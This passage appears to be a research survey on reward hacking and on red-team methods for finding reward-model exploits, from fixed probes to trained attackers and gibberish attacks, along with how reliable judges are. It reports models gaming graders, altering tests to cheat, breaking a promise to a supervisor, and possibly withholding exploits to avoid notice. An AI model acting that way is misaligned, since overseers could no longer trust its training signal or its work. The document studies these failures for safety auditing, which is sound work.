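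Even without tools, a policy can reach rare exploits in stages. Suppose an exploit needs two unusual features, each of which appears independently in one answer in a thousand. The starting policy combines them only once in a million answers. But if one feature slightly raises the score by itself, training may make it common, and then about one answer in a thousand will contain both. This can happen when the reward model gives graded scores. A judge that outputs only yes or no, and accepts only the full combination, gives no reward for one feature alone. Sampling the starting policy is therefore a better guide to what training will find with such a judge than with graded scores.

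The policy can exploit the reward model's errors without intending to. GRPO would reinforce a typing error if the reward model happened to give it a high score, and the lone bracket in Huang and colleagues' training run could have begun as such an accident. Evidence that a policy is honest, or has no plan to cheat, is therefore weaker protection here than against a deliberate adversary.

### When the search becomes deliberate

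Some policies reason about what will earn a high score. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, examined part of the reinforcement learning that gave o3 its capabilities, before any safety training. As training went on, the model wrote more about how it might be rewarded, graded or monitored. In one test, its reasoning stayed about the same length while the share of answers with such thoughts kept rising, so longer reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The model also searched its surroundings more often for a grader it assumed was there. However, the observed rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low during this part of training.

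A model's written reasoning is an uncertain guide to what it would do, because it can act on a belief it never states. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a study that measures behaviour directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward hacking can occur without reward-seeking, since a policy may learn a trick by repetition without having any concept of a grader.

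Researchers measured reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs. They trained two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. Telling the model only about the grader's preference did not work, because the model tended to assume that everyone else shared that preference.

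The team tested the method on three models it had trained to please the grader, users and the developer's leadership, respectively. The method identified the right target in most tests but was less reliable for the model trained to please users.

They then applied it to four versions of o3 saved at different points in its capability training, again before safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly, though the increase was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two. Preferences between parties other than the grader changed much less, so the model had not just become more responsive to the invented documents overall.

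The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents said that the grader rewards completing the task while leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time if they said the reverse. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

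This is good evidence that one long training run made a model more responsive to what it believed its grader wanted, but weaker evidence about training in general. Højmark and colleagues had only one run to study, used mostly short programming tasks, and acknowledge that training on invented documents may have side effects. The versions they tested had no safety training, so the figures do not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

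A policy that deliberately searches for exploits can work out what a judge probably checks and write an answer that it would almost never have produced at random. Thaman found an explicit rationale in the written reasoning of 72% of exploit episodes, though the models often presented the shortcut as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Once a policy has learned to think about the grader, it may arrive at a known trick by reasoning, so measuring how often the starting policy produces that trick would be less useful for predicting later training.

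Training may also reinforce the habit of working out what the grader will reward, and that habit can outlast any particular exploit. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by altering the tests. The invented documents discussed only coding style, not cheating, but beliefs about which style the grader rewards still shifted this model's style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model that had learned to cheat showed a much smaller increase, from 2 points to 15. Where the habit is strong, repairing one flaw in a reward model may only lead the policy to search for another, as a red team would.

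A policy that deliberately searches for the reward model's errors resembles the adversary in control evaluations, and comparing its capability with the red team's becomes more important. An undirected search depends mainly on which answers the policy happens to sample, while a deliberate one also depends on how well the policy can reason about the reward model. A deliberate policy might even hold back an exploit because it expects someone to notice, in which case a training run with no visible exploits would be weaker evidence that the reward model is sound.

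Deliberate search has one advantage for developers in that it can leave a record in the policy's written reasoning, though it won't always do so. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In about 5% of the episodes sampled, the monitor detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning had mentioned one.

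## How red teams search a reward model, and what weak searches miss

Methods for finding a reward model's errors differ mainly in how much they use its scores. The simplest apply a prepared list of changes to existing answers and record how the scores change. Stronger methods use each score to choose the next attempt, and the strongest train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores too highly. The table lists the main methods in rough order of strength.

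| Method | What it uses | What it optimises | Answers it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probes and rewordings | Existing answers and a list of changes | Nothing | Variants that someone thought of in advance |
| Word-by-word editing | Scores, sometimes gradients | The score of a bad answer | Texts within a few hundred edits of that answer |
| Score-guided decoding | Scores of unfinished answers | The score, plus fluency | Answers that a badly behaved model might write |
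| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | Scores of complete answers | An objective that the red team designs | Whatever the attacker can learn to write |

### Fixed probes and rewordings

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered pairs of answers from a standard benchmark in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing the text, adding typos, putting spaces around punctuation and renaming variables in programs. It then tested whether ten leading reward models still preferred the better answer.

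One of the team's changes was to swap the layouts of correct and wrong mathematics answers. In the original benchmark, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every wrong one puts it under a heading. After the swap, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. Part of the reward models' apparent skill at mathematics therefore came from scoring boxed answers higher, which a policy might exploit by boxing wrong answers.

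Fixed probes take little effort to run, show which feature of an answer caused an error, and make reward models easy to compare. The most accurate of seven models of one type lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes, so a high benchmark score was a poor guide to robustness. But fixed probes don't adapt to the reward model's scores, so they can test only for weaknesses someone has already imagined. Wu and colleagues expect that changes learned for a particular reward model would do more damage.

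Language models can add to the list of probes. *BiasScope* (2026) uses a teacher model to propose new biases based on a judge's mistakes and the judge's own explanations of them. It keeps a proposed bias only if it is not already on the list and a further test confirms it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) reports six possible weaknesses derived from just 50 pairs of scored answers, including a tendency to reward redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

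Red teams can also assemble probes from parts. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compose harmful requests from lists of topics, personas, goals and tactics, and to write a harmful and a safe answer to each. This tests both whether the policy complies with the request and whether the reward model overrates the harmful answer. The system then draws more often on the parts that worked. It found failures at a rate of 63.5% before the team repaired both models, and 4.3% afterwards.

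That fall is good evidence that the repairs worked against requests of this sort, but weaker evidence about other attacks. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that what the system can find depends on its lists. Much of the variety in ARES's attacks also comes from the requests. In training, the developer chooses the prompts and the policy can vary only its answers, so some of the failures ARES finds may never come up.

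### Editing an answer word by word

A program can search more widely if it keeps the changes that raise the score and builds on them. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) started from 300 answers that a reward model had correctly scored below better ones. At each step, their program scored 256 edited versions of an answer and kept the best 16 for the next step. It could run for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 scores per answer. An attack succeeded if the edited answer outscored the better one.

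Random changes to letters and words succeeded in 93% of attacks on a reward model with no special training. Word swaps guided by the reward model's gradients succeeded in 95%, and swaps proposed by a separate language model succeeded in 99%. The language model's swaps also took fewer steps, an average of 49 compared with 94 for the gradient-guided swaps, counting each failed attack as 512 steps. Access to the reward model's weights was therefore less useful than a good source of plausible changes.

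A simpler test would have made the same reward model look much more robust. When the researchers inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer, the score rose in only 2.3% of cases. Tamber and colleagues warn that searching for edits with a small budget can also make a reward model look more robust than it is.

This kind of search changes an existing answer a little at a time. It is a good way to test whether odd wording can get a bad answer a high score, but even with a large budget, it is poorly suited to finding a completely different way of answering.

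### Letting the score guide the writing

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, write answers from scratch instead of editing old ones. Their method, REFORM, aims to produce bad answers that the reward model scores highly. To make the answers bad, they train a language model on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it learns to write the kind of answer people rejected. To raise the score, they use the reward model to choose among the language model's most likely next tokens.

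At position $i$ of the answer, the method picks the token

$$v^{*} = \arg\max_{v\,\in\,\text{top-}k}\Big[R_\theta(x,[y_{<i},v]) + \alpha \log \pi^{-}(v\,|\,x,y_{<i})\Big].$$

Here $\pi^{-}$ is the badly behaved model, $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far, and top-$k$ is the set of the $k$ most likely next tokens under $\pi^{-}$. The first term is the reward model's score for the unfinished answer with token $v$ added. The second term favours tokens that are likely under $\pi^{-}$, which keeps the text fluent, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it does so. With $k = 5$, a 200-token answer requires about 1,000 reward model scores.

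The reward model's scores steer the search, so it needs no list of suspected weaknesses. But the reward model was trained on complete answers, so its score for an unfinished one only roughly predicts the final score. Each search also starts from scratch, so a trick found on one prompt doesn't help with the next.

Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with random changes and with asking a language model to alter particular attributes of an answer. REFORM was better at finding good answers with scores that were too low. It was only about as good as the simpler methods at finding bad answers with scores that were too high, which are the ones a policy could exploit.

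It found more of these exploits when it could choose from ten or more tokens at each position, but the answers became less readable. The researchers kept the limit at five because they wanted examples for retraining the reward model, without meaningless text. That restriction would be a mistake in an audit, where unreadable exploits are still worth finding. Policies have learned to write gibberish when a verifier accepted it, as Huang and colleagues saw in their collapsed training run.

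### Training an attacker

With reinforcement learning, a red team can train an attacker that carries what it learns from one prompt to the next. The hard part is choosing what to reward. An attacker that earns reward only for high scores is just an ordinary policy, and many of its best-scoring answers will be good ones. In their method Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues therefore use a second reward model as a sign that an answer is bad. The attacker's reward is

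$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\[2pt] R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$R_1$ is the score from the target, the reward model under attack, and $R_2$ is the score from the second reward model. The team rescaled both to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the starting policy's answers to prompt $x$. The constant $C$ ensures that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it. The team tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$, so a low score from the second model counts for much more than a very high score from the target.

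Suppose $\lambda$ is 10 and the threshold is 0. An answer that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the second model earns 1 + 20 = 21. An excellent answer that scores 3 with both earns 3 − 30 = −27, so the attacker learns to avoid good answers. The threshold stops the attacker from doing well with answers that both models score low. Without it, an answer that scored −2 with both would earn −2 + 20 = 18.

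A low score from the second model could be that model's mistake. The team checked this in a synthetic setting like that of Gao and colleagues, in which a large reward model supplies the gold score. The gap between the two reward models was almost uncorrelated with the gold score among the starting policy's ordinary answers (−0.05), but among the attacker's answers a larger gap usually meant a lower gold score (−0.70). Disagreement is therefore a useful sign of a bad answer when it is extreme, as the attacker tries to make it.

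In the synthetic setting, the target and the second model learned from the same data in a different random order. The team tested the attacker on 128 new prompts, taking the best of four attempts at each by the same measure of disagreement. Under their strict criterion, an attack succeeds if the target scores the answer above the starting policy's average while the gold score is at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. They also attacked three public reward models, using the looser criterion of whether people judged the target's preferred answer to be the worse one.

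| Method | Synthetic setting (strict) | Skywork, 27 billion parameters | Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | Nemotron-4, 340 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style change | 0% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Word substitution | 0% | 20% | 13% | 18% |
| Ordinary policy, trained three times too long | 1.34% | 20% | 24% | 18% |
| Adv-RM attacker | 100% | 100% | 83% | 79% |

Word substitution and style changes did badly partly because they alter an answer too little. Replacing words with synonyms rarely turns a decent answer into a terrible one, so the reward model seldom has a chance to make a large error. Word-by-word editing did much better in Tamber and colleagues' experiments, where the answers were already bad and only the score had to change.

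The ordinary policy had trained against the target for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, but it often still wrote good answers, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. For the public reward models, the rates from human judges are based on only 50 examples per method, and language models used as judges sometimes gave quite different rates. But the attacker's lead over the other methods in the human judgements is too large to be due to chance.

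The attacker's success depended heavily on its objective. Its strict success rate on the training prompts was 93%, but this fell to 16% when the team gave the two reward models equal weight and to zero when they removed the threshold. It fell to 73% when they stopped filtering the answers for high disagreement. Reinforcement learning with a poorly chosen objective would have been a weak search, and its failure could have made the target look safe.

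Each public reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model, for example, overrated answers that only repeated the prompt. Bukharin and colleagues found that some exploits transferred weakly in tests involving the Skywork model, and none transferred between the two Nemotron models. Some exploits do carry over, such as the opening phrases with no answer after them that fooled many of the judges Zhao and colleagues tested, but a red team can't rely on a collection of exploits from other reward models.

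Adv-RM also misses answers that both reward models overrate, because training pushes the attacker away from them. With $\lambda$ at 10, a persuasive wrong answer that scores 2 with both models earns 2 − 20 = −18. This gap could be serious, because reward models trained on similar data may well share errors. The attack stopped working after two rounds of repair, which is evidence mainly about errors on which the two models disagreed.

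Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) combine attack and defence in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They train an attacker against a fixed reward model while a second model learns to detect the exploits.

### Searching outside natural language

Adv-RM's attacker starts as an ordinary language model, so its answers mostly stay within natural language. TOMPA, the gibberish attack by Zhang and colleagues, removes this limit. It uses only the target's scores, with no KL penalty. It also needs no second reward model to recognise bad answers, since people can easily see that its output is gibberish.

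The researchers ran two versions of the attack against their top-ranked reward model and compared each answer's score with that of GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The gibberish scored higher in 97.6% of cases with one version and in all 800 cases with the other, while random text never scored higher. Against a second reward model, the two versions succeeded 97.9% and 92.9% of the time, and random text succeeded 1% of the time.

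The attacker had to learn which gibberish to write. The version that eventually succeeded every time beat GPT-5's answers only about 1% of the time before training. A red team that tried random text on the top-ranked model would have found no exploit, and might have concluded that the reward model could recognise nonsense.

Even the length limit on answers can determine whether a search succeeds. For one version of the attack, the researchers truncated the finished answers and scored what remained. Answers cut to 1,792 tokens or fewer scored below GPT-5's on average, but the average jumped from about 7 to above 30 at the full 2,048 tokens. A red team with a lower length limit would have missed this weakness. When a red team restricts length, readability or starting point and finds nothing, its result doesn't rule out weaknesses outside those restrictions.

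### When ordinary training finds what a search missed

A search with full access to the reward model can still do worse than ordinary training. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution, not only the final answer. One, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is meant to find the first wrong step in a mathematics solution. The study used the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution.

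The researchers first used the reward models' gradients to look for short sequences of tokens that would raise the scores of wrong solutions. The search worked well on a smaller reward model from the Skywork family. Adding 100 tokens raised the average score of eight wrong solutions from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same tokens raised the scores of solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The search failed on the Qwen model. The wrong solutions averaged 0.66 without added tokens, and the best result with 100 added tokens was 0.44. The researchers concluded that this model resisted the attack entirely.

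They then trained a small policy against the same Qwen model with GRPO. Within the first 100 steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and the share of correct answers fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop.

The gradient search had more information than the policy, but it could only add tokens to a solution that contained a wrong step, and that step could still keep the lowest score down. The policy could avoid making wrong mathematical claims by leaving out the mathematics altogether.

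A much weaker method had given a hint of this flaw. In one of their fixed probes, Tiwari and colleagues deleted the question and gave the Qwen model only the solution. The score fell by just 0.07 on average, which suggests that whether a solution answered the question hardly affected its score. A developer who ran only the most sophisticated search would have missed this clue, so it makes sense to run the simpler probes too.

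Whether a search fails therefore depends on the search method as well as the reward model. In Bukharin and colleagues' synthetic setting, a developer who relied on word substitution would have recorded no strict successes on the 128 test prompts, although the trained attacker found an exploit for every one.

A search method's past success makes its failure against a new target more informative only if the new target has similar weaknesses. The gradient search by Tiwari and colleagues failed against the Qwen process reward model, which had a flaw that no insertion into a wrong solution was likely to reveal. The failure looked like good evidence of robustness because the search had just succeeded against another process reward model.

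### Whether a red team can search better than the policy

The Adv-RM experiments favour the view that red-teaming a reward model can meet the conservative-adversary standard. The attacker and the ordinary policy both used reinforcement learning against the same target, but with different objectives. The attacker found far more serious errors, even though the ordinary policy had trained well past its best point. Training the attacker took about 12 hours on 16 graphics processors, the same as a normal policy training run in these experiments. If a red team has as much training compute as the policy, a purpose-built attacker can find exploits that ordinary training of similar length does not.

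The attacker's lead is less reassuring as evidence of coverage. The ordinary policy drifted towards too much formatting, but the attacker's objective steers it away from any quirk that both reward models overrate. If both overrated heavy formatting, that objective would have given the attacker little incentive to find this quirk, however successful it was at finding others.

The ordinary policy can still be harmful even if its success rate is low. If each of the 128 prompts were an independent try with a 1.34% chance of a serious exploit, the chance of at least one would be about 82%. Further training could then make that exploit common.

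The gradient search's failure against the Qwen model is more of a problem for that method than for red teams in general. The training run that exposed the flaw was short and used a policy with only 1.5 billion parameters, so a red team could have run it. Tiwari and colleagues recommend testing a reward model with this kind of training before relying on it. A red team that adds this test to purpose-built attacks no longer depends on guessing the right restrictions for its search.

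The results are weaker evidence about exploits that take skill to write, such as convincing false proofs. The Adv-RM attacker began as a model with eight billion parameters and fooled a more capable reward model with 340 billion, but the exploits it found were crude.

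## Deciding whether a highly scored answer is really bad

Auditors of a reward model must find answers that it scores highly and also decide which of those answers are bad. Control evaluations mostly avoid this second difficulty. A judge still has to rule on the red team's proposals, but the developer can usually define the forbidden outcome in advance and then check whether it happened.

A red team that attacks a reward model can't check its results so easily. If developers had an easy and reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones, they could use it as the reward and would hardly need a reward model. The red team therefore relies on a gold standard that is itself sometimes wrong. The policy doesn't have this problem, because training reinforces an exploit whether or not anyone knows the answer is bad.

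### How much the result depends on the judge

Bukharin and colleagues developed Adv-RM, which trains an attacker to find answers on which two reward models disagree. To assess it, they used human annotators, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's large model Llama 405B as judges. An attack succeeded if the target reward model preferred one of two answers and the judge preferred the other.

| Target of the attack | Success by human judgement | By DeepSeek-R1 | By Llama 405B |
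|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The judges roughly agree about two of the targets. For Llama-Nemotron, however, a developer who used only Llama 405B as the judge would have concluded that most of the attacks failed. The gap of 59 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance, even with so few human judgements.

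Bukharin and colleagues warn that the exploits may also fool language models used as judges. Llama 405B belongs to the same family as this target, so the two may share weaknesses, though the experiment didn't test this. The scoring rule could also explain part of the gap. A model's verdict counted only if it preferred the same answer in both orders, so a successful attack would have looked like a failure if the judge had no consistent preference.

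Judges can also overstate how often an attack succeeds. When the team attacked the Skywork model by replacing words with synonyms, DeepSeek-R1 counted 56% of the attacks as successes, while people counted only 20%.

Suppose a red team collects 1,000 highly scored answers, of which 50 are exploits, and its judge recognises 20% of exploits. The red team then reports 10 exploits, so the rate appears to be 1% when it is 5%. A recognition rate of 20% is plausible, since Llama 405B's success rate for the attacks on Llama-Nemotron was only 29% of the human figure.

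If the developer then fixes the 10 reported exploits in the reward model, the other 40 may remain. The next audit could find nothing, and the developer might take this as evidence that the fix worked.

Collecting more answers helps only if the judge's misses are random. If the judge has an independent 20% chance of recognising each of ten examples of one kind of exploit, it will flag at least one 89% of the time. But if the judge overrates that kind of answer for the same reason the reward model does, it may miss every example, however many are collected.

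### Second reward models and panels of judges

Bukharin and colleagues concede that a second reward model can't expose an error it shares with the first. This limit has been known since 2023, when Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal trained policies against ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models (*Helping or Herding?*). The ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all their members made similar errors.

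Beigi and colleagues compared Adv-RM with their own defence, which trains a detector on the reward model's internal activity. They measured sycophancy as how often a policy abandoned correct answers when the user disagreed. With one of the base models they tested, the rate was 48% after training with Adv-RM and 36% with their defence. They attribute the difference to biases that Adv-RM's two reward models share. That explanation is plausible, but they compared two complete defences and did not isolate the cause.

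Choosing judges from different companies may not solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers from a standard benchmark. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

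$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the panel is equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but would have been wrong together on fewer than one if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right only 91% of the time. Both studies used ordinary benchmark questions, so they do not show how often judges would be wrong together about answers an attacker had designed to score highly.

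Weaker judges can still be useful. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel's effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. An audit could send an answer to a person whenever the weaker models object, even if the strongest ones all approve.

No analysis of the judges' scores alone can rule out an error that they all share, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Leaving aside constant differences between judges, write judge $j$'s score as $r_j = q + e_j$, where $q$ is the answer's true quality and $e_j$ is the judge's error. Adding any amount $h$ to the quality and subtracting it from every error leaves all the scores unchanged:

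$$r_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h)$$

If three judges all give an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and all three may have overrated it by 5. The judges agree in both cases, so we need evidence from outside the panel, or an extra assumption about the judges' errors, to know which is true.

### A simulated gold standard

Researchers can avoid uncertainty about true quality by treating one reward model's scores as the truth, as Gao and colleagues did when they trained smaller reward models on a larger one's labels. This standard is exact, and researchers can use it as often as they like. The setup works well for comparing search methods because researchers know which attacks succeeded.

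It is less useful for deciding whether an answer is bad in the ordinary sense. In their synthetic experiments, Bukharin and colleagues used Llama-Nemotron as the gold standard, although their attack fooled that same model in 83% of cases by human judgement. If both the small reward model and Llama-Nemotron scored an answer full of gibberish highly, the experiment would count it as good.

The artificial setting also leaves out exploits that come from human labeling mistakes. The small reward model learns from labels that are correct by definition, so its errors come from limited data and imperfect learning. A reward model that learns from people can also pick up their mistakes, such as a preference for confident answers. A search that succeeds against errors from limited data and imperfect learning may do worse against errors learned from people.

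### Tasks with checkable answers

Math problems with known answers provide a gold standard that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used school-level word problems to measure how often judges accepted wrong answers as policies trained against them. The judges saw each question and solution but not the correct answer. At the start, the strongest judge accepted 16% of the wrong answers from one policy and 22% from another. Later in training, it accepted 47% and 54%, and the other judges accepted 76–99%.

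The policies did not become measurably better at mathematics. With one weak judge, accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 2%. When Wang instead rewarded correct answers, the larger policy's accuracy rose by about five points, but the smaller one's did not clearly improve.

The strongest judge therefore went from recognising roughly 80% of wrong answers to recognising about half. A red team that tests its judge only on ordinary answers may badly overestimate how many exploits the judge will recognise. In this experiment, the policies trained against the judge itself. A judge not used in training could recognise more wrong answers, but only to the extent that it makes different errors.

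Many of the answers that fooled the judges looked like honest work. In one that the strongest judge accepted, the policy correctly calculated that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Even here, the automatic checker used as the gold standard made some mistakes. Wang examined 300 answers that the checker had marked wrong and a judge had accepted, and found that the checker had misread 17 of them. That error rate is small, and a person can correct the mistakes.

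Most tasks have no such checker, which is the greater limitation. A correct final number also doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. To grade written proofs, developers often rely on language models again. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader built on OpenAI's o3 that made errors on 29% of o3's own solutions, a higher rate than for the other models tested. One of its weaknesses was accepting sophisticated arguments that were wrong.

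A judge that does well on mathematics may also be unreliable elsewhere. Afrin and Shihab compared two models that could each serve as a quality standard. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where one model tended to give lower scores to answers that the other scored higher. At least one model must have been a poor guide to quality on those prompts.

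### Human judges

People easily recognise some exploits, such as gibberish or an answer that only repeats the question, but they have more trouble with persuasive wrong answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer science and logic questions and then discuss some of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which they had instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the final question, where the model always disagreed with the student, students switched to its answer 82% of the time when it was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had chosen questions on which the students were unsure, so they estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

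Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to trust an unreliable assistant less. Without that feedback, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. Annotators in an audit are usually like the group without feedback, because nobody has the correct answers to give them.

These rates may be too high for an audit, because conversation was more persuasive than a short written hint, and annotators normally read a finished answer without discussing it. Truth had an advantage when people were already confident, which is a reason to hire experts. But GPT-4.5 dates from early 2025, and today's policies may be more persuasive.

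Written answers can mislead people even if nobody has told the model to deceive. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students compared chatbots' answers to questions about digital circuits. On seven questions that no chatbot had answered correctly, students judged a wrong answer to be correct 68% of the time. Asking them which model was right may have encouraged them to pick one, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often they would approve a wrong answer shown by itself.

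### People helped by models

Showing annotators a model's opinion can make them worse at the most important part of their job. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as detecting deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. One form of help showed people a model's three best candidate answers with reasons. Another split the task into parts and filled in most of the answers.

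| | No help, first comparison | Three candidate answers | No help, second comparison | Divided task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Where the model was right, accuracy rose by 7 and 12 points. With the divided task, overall accuracy also rose slightly, so anyone who looked only at the average could miss the loss in cases where the model was wrong. The researchers did not design the comparison to establish cause and effect, and differences between the groups may explain some of the change. But the loss matters here because an exploit that has fooled the assisting model is a case where the model is wrong.

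Other results are less discouraging. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people a model's two most likely answers. Accuracy rose by 17 points when the model's suggestions were right and did not change significantly when they were wrong. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that reviewers with AI help generally did better than people or the AI alone, and relied on the AI's mistakes in only a few cases. That is good evidence for reviewing ordinary documents, but it may not apply to red-teaming, where an attacker selects answers because they fool a model.

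The form of help also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that people relied too much on a model's verdict when they also saw its evidence and reasoning. Showing them two opposing arguments avoided this, possibly because they ignored both.

It may be safer to record each person's verdict before showing them the model's. In the study by Shi and colleagues, human and model errors correlated at 0.41, compared with 0.60 for errors by two models, so independent human verdicts added information. On 12.7% of all items, people without help were right and the model was wrong. Automatic methods for choosing between the two verdicts gained nothing on average. Auditors don't have to choose, because they can investigate any answer that either the person or the model marks as bad.

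### Counting every unusual answer as an exploit

A more cautious red team could count every unusual answer with a high score as an exploit, without deciding whether it is bad. A failed search would then be stronger evidence, because a judge could no longer excuse gibberish. The price is false alarms, and it varies greatly between tasks. Among very highly scored answers in their experiments, Beigi and colleagues counted:

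- 32 genuine answers and 74 exploits in the sycophancy task
- 10 genuine answers and 109 exploits where the reward model favoured length
- 2 genuine answers and 303 exploits in a coding task where policies could cheat on the tests.

Treating all of these answers as exploits would have been wrong 30% of the time in the first task and less than 1% in the last. False alarms would probably be more common with a better reward model, because fewer of its high scores would be mistakes.

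Good answers can be unusual too. Mathematicians grading for *IMProofBench* (2025) were surprised by correct solutions that used approaches they did not know. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts reviewed 29 proofs that an AI judge had marked as wrong and found three were correct. The judge had compared them with a more extensive human proof and mistaken a difference in scope for a missing case.

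False alarms waste reviewers' time. They can also distort training, because if a developer retrains the reward model with the wrongly flagged answers as rejected examples, the model may learn to penalise original work. The rule also misses exploits that don't look unusual, such as the neat solution with one wrong sum. Human and automatic judges are most likely to miss these exploits too.

### Finding an exploit without recognising it

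The probability $d$ that a red team finds an existing exploit is the probability that the team produces it multiplied by the probability that the team's gold standard then classifies it as an exploit. Suppose a red team produces an existing exploit 90% of the time, but its gold standard correctly classifies only 20% of such exploits. Then $d$ is 0.18. If the chance that an exploit exists was 50% before the search, it is still 45% after the team reports finding none. A team that produced the exploit only 30% of the time but always classified it correctly would reduce the chance further, to 41%.

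A red team can search better than the policy and still fail the conservative-adversary standard, because it has to recognise an exploit as well as find it, while the policy only has to produce it. This is a minor obstacle for crude exploits, which people can recognise at a glance, but a serious one for persuasive wrong answers to open-ended questions. For those, a stronger search may only give the red team more exploits that it mistakes for good work.

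## How far a small search can speak for a full training run

Even a red team that recognises every exploit it sees may miss some that the policy finds, because the policy usually writes far more answers than the red team sees. This risk is easiest to calculate for the simplest audit, in which the auditor randomly samples answers from the starting policy and checks whether the reward model overrates any of them.

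### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the starting policy's answers are exploits. If an auditor draws $N$ independent answers, the chance that none of them is an exploit is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest frequency that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\log 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

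The approximation works because $\log(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. The result, $3/N$, is the 95% upper bound on how often the exploits occur. If they were more common than that, the auditor would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing none.

Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers to measure how often a policy used certain tricks before training. If an audit of that size finds no exploit, the upper bound on the exploit's rate is 3/4,000, or about 1 in 1,300. Their training runs were small, but each still produced 76,800 answers (300 steps of 256). The table shows how likely samples of different sizes are to include an exploit that appears in 1 of every 100,000 answers, if the policy doesn't change. The last two rows use the batch size of *MiMo-V2.6*, which is 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks.

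| Search | Answers | Expected number of exploits | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 4,000 | 0.04 | 4% |
| Small training run | 76,800 | 0.77 | 54% |
| One step with the large batch | 25,088 | 0.25 | 22% |
| Twelve steps with the large batch | 301,056 | 3.0 | 95% |

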